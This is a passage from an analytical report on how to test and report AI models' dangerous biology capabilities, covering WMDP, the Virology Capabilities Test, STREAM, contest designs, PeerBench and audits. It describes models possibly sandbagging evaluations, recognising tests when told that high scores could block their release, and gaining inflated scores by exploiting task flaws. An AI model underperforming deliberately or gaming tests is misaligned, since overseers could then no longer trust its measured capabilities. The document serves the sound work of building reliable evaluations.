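A model might know the harmless material but lack the dangerous knowledge, or the reverse. To check for this, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive. They tested each model before and after unlearning, a procedure that tries to delete hazardous knowledge from a model. Each time, accuracy on these private questions was similar to accuracy on the public ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two models, and a score of 65% on 122 questions has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

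A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score is harder to interpret, because a model may answer many factual questions correctly and still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The questions had also been public for two years by 2026, so a newer model may score well because it was trained on them.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

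The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical work with viruses, and its organisers share the questions under restrictions instead of publishing them. The full test has 322 questions, and expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Developers were still using it in November 2026, when Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* included a text-only part of it.

Experts may score that low because the questions are very difficult, the scoring is strict, or some official answers are wrong. The comparison with experts is therefore hard to interpret without an account of how the answers were verified. Experts who miss nearly four questions in five can't easily confirm the answer key, and restricted access leaves fewer people to find mistakes, as it did with FrontierMath.

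### What STREAM asks developers to report

Developers usually publish the results of such tests in a report that accompanies a new model. STREAM is a proposed standard for how these reports present tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

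A bare statement that a model scored 38% on a virology test would fail nearly all of its requirements:

| Part of the report | What it should state |
|---|---|
| Threat | What danger the test is relevant to, which scores would rule it in or out, and an example question |
| Test | Number and type of questions, how the answers were checked, and how people or models graded |
| Effort | Exact model version, safeguards switched on, and methods used to get the best performance |
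| Results | Average or best score, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | Who the human experts were and how they took the test, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | Conclusions, what would have changed them, and any notable disagreement |

These details can change what a score means. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols to require open-ended answers. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who didn't know about the change would wrongly compare the score with earlier ones. A company can also make a model look harmless by testing it only with its safeguards on, even though somebody may later bypass them.

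STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, recommends that companies give any detail too dangerous to publish to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. A contest organiser could do the same. But STREAM covers only how companies report a test, so a badly designed test can still meet the standard if the report describes it fully.

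### Questions and answers that nobody can publish

Running the test creates more hazardous text, so hiding the questions doesn't remove the hazard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group formed by nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in its July 2026 guide *Best Practice* to keep complete logs of what a model read and wrote. In a test on pathogens, those logs could become a collection of dangerous instructions. Multiple-choice questions reduce this risk, since the final answer is only a letter. But they also include the right answer among the options, which a person planning an attack wouldn't have.

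WMDP offers the best reply, which is that an organiser can publish the safer questions and keep a small hazardous set private to check that scores on the two still agree. Outsiders can then look for errors in most of the test, and only a few cleared people need to see the rest. This stops working if a developer changes its model so that scores on the published questions no longer reflect the model's dangerous knowledge.

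Unlearning shows how that could happen. It cut one model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its general knowledge score fell by only 1.5 points. Li and colleagues didn't train on the questions, but they did use scientific papers that were sources for them. If the model has lost the dangerous knowledge, the low score is correct. But a developer could delete what the known papers contain and leave equally dangerous knowledge from other papers untouched. New questions from other sources would be the obvious way to test for this.

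### When the developer would rather score low

A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can oblige a developer to add safeguards or delay a release. A developer can get a low score without cheating by using a simple harness, setting a small budget and stopping as soon as the result looks reassuring.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when AISI raised the token limit in its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to present results that are still improving at the limit as lower bounds, and calls avoidable lack of effort a failure of measurement.

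A low success rate can also understate a serious capability if attempts are cheap. If a model succeeds 2% of the time and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average ($50 / 0.02), which a well-funded attacker could easily afford. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

An organiser can address this obstacle by making its own team responsible for getting the best performance out of each model. To avoid tuning to the final questions, the International Network's guide suggests that the team explore the task with two to five questions, adjust its prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the set, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. If only 150 hazardous questions were available, 30 to 45 would remain for the final score, and the score of a model that got half of them right would have a standard error of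 7 to 9 percentage points. The guide treats these percentages as a rule of thumb. A permanent institution could do better by tuning on questions retired from earlier rounds.

A contest could also reverse the incentive by awarding a prize to the outside team that gets the highest score from a given model. Several teams competing for a prize would probably find more dangerous capabilities than a single team working for the developer. However, they would need access to the model with its safeguards off, and developers have good security reasons to limit how many people get that access.

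### When the model recognises the test

The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead to its release being blocked or its knowledge being deleted. The model still answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of these samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it knew its alignment was being tested. Apollo found no such signs in the samples without those consequences. OpenAI interprets the results as little evidence of deliberate underperformance, but also as a reason for caution.

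That is fair for the questions Apollo used. It doesn't show what a model would do in a test where it could fail more subtly, for example by choosing a slightly worse laboratory procedure. A model's suspicion can also affect its answers even if the model doesn't mention it.

Organisers can make underperformance harder by running the same questions with different stated consequences and in settings that look more like ordinary work. They can also read the model's reasoning, if the developer provides it. To test these checks, organisers could include a few models trained to underperform, without telling the assessors which ones. As in trojan detection contests, catching a planted fault wouldn't prove that the assessors could catch one that arose naturally.

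Scores can also be too high. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. People then reviewed the runs and found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours. An organiser can't correct either kind of error from the final scores alone. Assessors need to see what the model wrote, so an enclave that releases only summary figures would be a poor place for this test.

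### How far a question is from a weapon

Even an honest, well-checked score is only indirect evidence of danger. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asks whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a biological weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. The Forum is an industry group of leading AI developers, which would benefit from the second answer, but the question is a good one because making a weapon also requires materials, equipment, manual skill and many steps in the right order.

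The most direct evidence comes from human uplift studies, in which researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Each study is slow and requires recruiting people, so nobody could run one for every new model. A reasonable approach is to screen models with questions first and run the studies only on those that score above a threshold.

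Once all the leading models pass the screen, it is useful mainly for smaller or downloadable models, as with hacking tasks. For the leading models, a shared institution would need to organise the uplift studies themselves, which is more like running a clinical trial than a contest.

### The LLM Olympiad without publication

Proposals for new contest institutions mostly assume that the organiser will eventually publish everything. In the LLM Olympiad, which Cruz and Aji model on school science olympiads, even the types of task stay secret until the event. A small committee collects tasks through an open call, seals them, and publishes a hash of the sealed archive so that anyone can later confirm the tasks haven't changed. Participants know the rules, budgets and answer format in advance. They freeze their models before the organiser reveals the first task and runs every entry on the same harness.

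Task authors can't enter models in the same round unless the organisers strictly separate the two roles. If somebody finds a fault in the scoring during the event, the organisers disclose it, fix it and rerun every entry. Separate groups set the rules, choose the tasks, run the entries and write the report.

Much of this would work for dangerous capabilities, but the loss of publication affects several steps:

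| Step | If the tasks come out afterwards | If they stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the models | Prevents last-minute tuning | Still does |
| Publish a hash | Anyone can check the tasks | Only people cleared to open the archive can |
| Find errors | Anyone can recheck the answers | Cleared auditors must do it |
| Credit the authors | They can cite their published tasks | They need payment or private recognition |
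| Retire used tasks | They become practice material | They are lost, unless the organiser reuses them |

Cruz and Aji suggest delaying the release of sensitive tasks or partly redacting them. A delay works for a software flaw that somebody will fix, but knowledge about a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades.

The single harness makes a comparison fair but may understate what a model can do with better tools, as the ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra showed. Keeping the task types secret has a similar effect, because teams can't prepare the best tools without knowing what kind of task to expect.

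Cruz and Aji also give less weight to results from models that stay on a company's servers, since the company could change the model or send questions to a different one. Their strongest guarantee covers only models that participants hand over. Most models that would be tested for dangerous capabilities stay on company servers, so the organiser would need an enclave to offer a comparable guarantee.

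The proposal comes from a position paper, and nobody has yet tried the full procedure. An annual event would also come too late for many decisions. A company planning a March release needs results by February, and a model can cause harm inside the company before it is released.

### PeerBench and the reviewer who disagrees

PeerBench addresses the timing problem with a continuous supply of tests. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the platform, which has a working prototype. A contributor writes a private test with a scoring program, commits to the test with a hash, runs it on the registered models and records the answers. At least three reviewers see small random parts of the test as images and rate its quality from −1 to 2. The platform later retires the test and publishes everything, including the models' answers.

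Better tests count for more in a model's score. If q is a test's average rating and r is its contributor's reputation, its weight is the larger of zero and

0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, r/100).

The example formula that Wohnig and colleagues offer can give a test that reviewers consider harmful to the set more weight than one they rate positively. If a newcomer with no reputation writes a test that reviewers rate 0.3, its weight is 0.21. If a veteran with a reputation of 200 writes one that they rate −0.5, its weight is 0.25, the sum of −0.35 from the rating and 0.6 from the veteran's reputation. Wohnig and colleagues leave the formula open to change, and giving every negatively rated test a weight of zero would fix this.

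The reviewers' incentives are a deeper problem. In PeerBench, a reviewer's reputation depends on how closely their ratings follow the consensus, and they can see other reviewers' ratings of the same test, so the safest strategy is to copy those ratings. Yet a lone dissenter can be right, as the review of Humanity's Last Exam showed. For hazardous questions, the dissenter may be the only person who has noticed a danger, and PeerBench would lower their reputation for saying so.

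Wohnig and colleagues also describe a choice that any such institution would face. It can test each model on request, which gives quick results but may expose a developer's later models to the same items through its earlier ones. Or it can test all registered models together on new items and then discard the items, which is fairer but makes developers wait and uses up items fast. The prototype favours quick results. Hazardous items are scarce and expensive, so the second option would soon use up the supply.

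A contest to test dangerous capabilities in biology couldn't have open registration or publish its answers. Even the partial images would expose dangerous text to strangers. A small group of vetted scientists could still commit to each test before anyone sees a score, have several people review it independently, and regularly replace old items. But they wouldn't have the large community that PeerBench relies on to catch what reviewers miss.

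### What the government network can offer

The International Network formed in November 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes and has since shifted its focus to the science of measurement. Its members are better placed than a private platform to handle dangerous test items because governments already have procedures for granting security clearances and storing secrets.

The institutes have also begun to share testing work. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, both hold the complete attack data from Gray Swan's follow-up contest, and Singapore's institute ran the second test in Google's enclave pilot. These cases show that institutes can work on the same models and data, but neither produced a regular test of dangerous capabilities with a shared set of test items.

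The July 2026 guide isn't a rulebook for one either, since it covers automatically graded tests that already exist and leaves out how to write a test and interpret the results. It also excludes safeguard evaluations, most questions about agents, and human uplift studies. Within those limits, its steps work well when test items are secret, because none of them requires publishing the items. Evaluators should decide on their methods in advance, run each item several times, compare automatic grades with human ones on a sample, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognized the test.

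### An illustrative design

The following hypothetical test would measure whether a model can solve practical problems in laboratory work with harmless viruses, as a proxy for work with dangerous ones.

1. **Collect.** Twenty vetted laboratories each supply nine results they haven't published. Each item describes an experiment that failed and four changes to the procedure, and asks which one worked. The ground truth is the laboratory's own measurement.

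2. **Check.** Two scientists from other laboratories read every item for hazards and ambiguity. Another laboratory repeats 18 of the 180 experiments. The organiser drops 30 items and keeps 150.

3. **Divide.** A hazard panel marks 100 items as publishable and 50 as restricted, because the techniques in them would also help with dangerous viruses.

4. **Run.** Each developer freezes a model and loads it into an enclave in a data centre it doesn't own. The organiser's team tunes its methods on retired items, then runs the new ones on a standard harness and on the developer's own. It reports both scores and uses the higher one to judge danger.

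5. **Assess.** Assessors read the answers and reasoning for refusals and signs of underperformance. They can't work for a participating developer or supply items.

6. **Release.** Once the laboratories publish their results, the organiser releases the 100 items. A government institute keeps the other 50, lets cleared auditors recheck the answers, and publishes the error rate.

The design borrows its source of truth from CASP, but it would fail in several ways that CASP doesn't.

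Of the things such a contest needs, test items are the most likely to run short. The laboratories that donate protein structures to CASP would have solved them anyway, but failed experiments are less often written up, and a laboratory that handles sensitive techniques may not be allowed to share its own. Vetting may discourage other laboratories from contributing.

The answers are also less certain. A change that fixed a failing experiment in one laboratory may not work in another. If two of the 18 repeated experiments failed, the estimated error rate would be 11%, with a standard error of 7 points, so the organiser could hardly tell whether the answer key was excellent or poor.

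Comparing the two groups of items would reveal only large differences in accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% on both groups. The difference between its scores on 100 and 50 items has a standard error of 8.5 points, so a gap of up to about 17 points could be chance. A developer that had deleted only the publishable kind of knowledge from its model might easily go undetected.

Publishing the ranking would create its own hazard, because attackers could use it to choose a model. The organiser could instead give each developer time to add safeguards, then report only whether its model had crossed a threshold. This would protect the public better than a leaderboard, but would give outside researchers much less information.

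### Shared tests or tests built for one developer

OpenAI makes the best case for fitting a test to the model. In its playbook, it distinguishes between comparing two models and finding out what one model can do at its best. A comparison needs the same tasks, budget and scoring for both models, with harnesses fixed in advance. Finding one model's limit requires the harness that a capable user would choose. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier parts of the session, which preserved the information the model needed.

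OpenAI advises outside evaluators on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline with Codex, its coding agent. Since GPT-5, it has also given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning. This help is useful, but OpenAI may benefit from a low score, so an organiser should treat the developer's harness as a minimum and keep trying others.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside tests can complement a developer's own but can't replace them. Internal teams know the model and how it was trained. Outsiders can repeat a surprising result, try different methods or supply expertise that the company lacks. The Forum considers repeating a result especially helpful when a score falls close to a danger threshold. It points out that few organisations can do such work well. But it lets developers decide when outside tests happen and how deep they go.

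Both positions allow for a shared test. The Forum calls for shared benchmarks, and OpenAI approves of METR's fixed set-up for comparing models. Different harnesses can use the same questions, as they do on ARC-AGI-3. The disagreement is about who decides when to test, which version to test and when to stop trying for a higher score.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving more of that power to independent auditors. Auditors would choose their own methods and examine the whole company, including its unpublished records and the models it uses only internally. Companies would have to accept standard terms, so they couldn't shop for a lenient auditor, and people moving between auditors and AI companies would face a waiting period. A separate body would supervise the auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models,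 and would gain from such a system.

Auditors could detect misleadingly low scores better than any exam could. Suppose a model scored 30% on a shared test, but the developer's own team had recorded 55% a month earlier. A contest organiser would see only the 30%. An auditor who could read internal results and interview staff would have a good chance of finding the difference and asking about it.

What an auditor can verify depends on how much access it gets. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Only the fourth would rule out serious deception by the company, and they say the top two aren't yet feasible. Auditors also need a common test, because they can't compare companies that each took a different one. Contests and audits would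 therefore be most useful together, with the contest supplying the common questions and the auditors checking that each company had entered the right model and made a real effort.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a way to show they comply. According to the International Network, the Code's safety chapter asks for evaluations that are internally sound, carry over to real conditions and can be reproduced.

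A developer can try to meet all of these demands with private tests, and none of them requires it to enter a shared one. But an outsider can repeat a test only with access to its questions and to the model, so the demand for reproducibility gives a shared institution a possible role.
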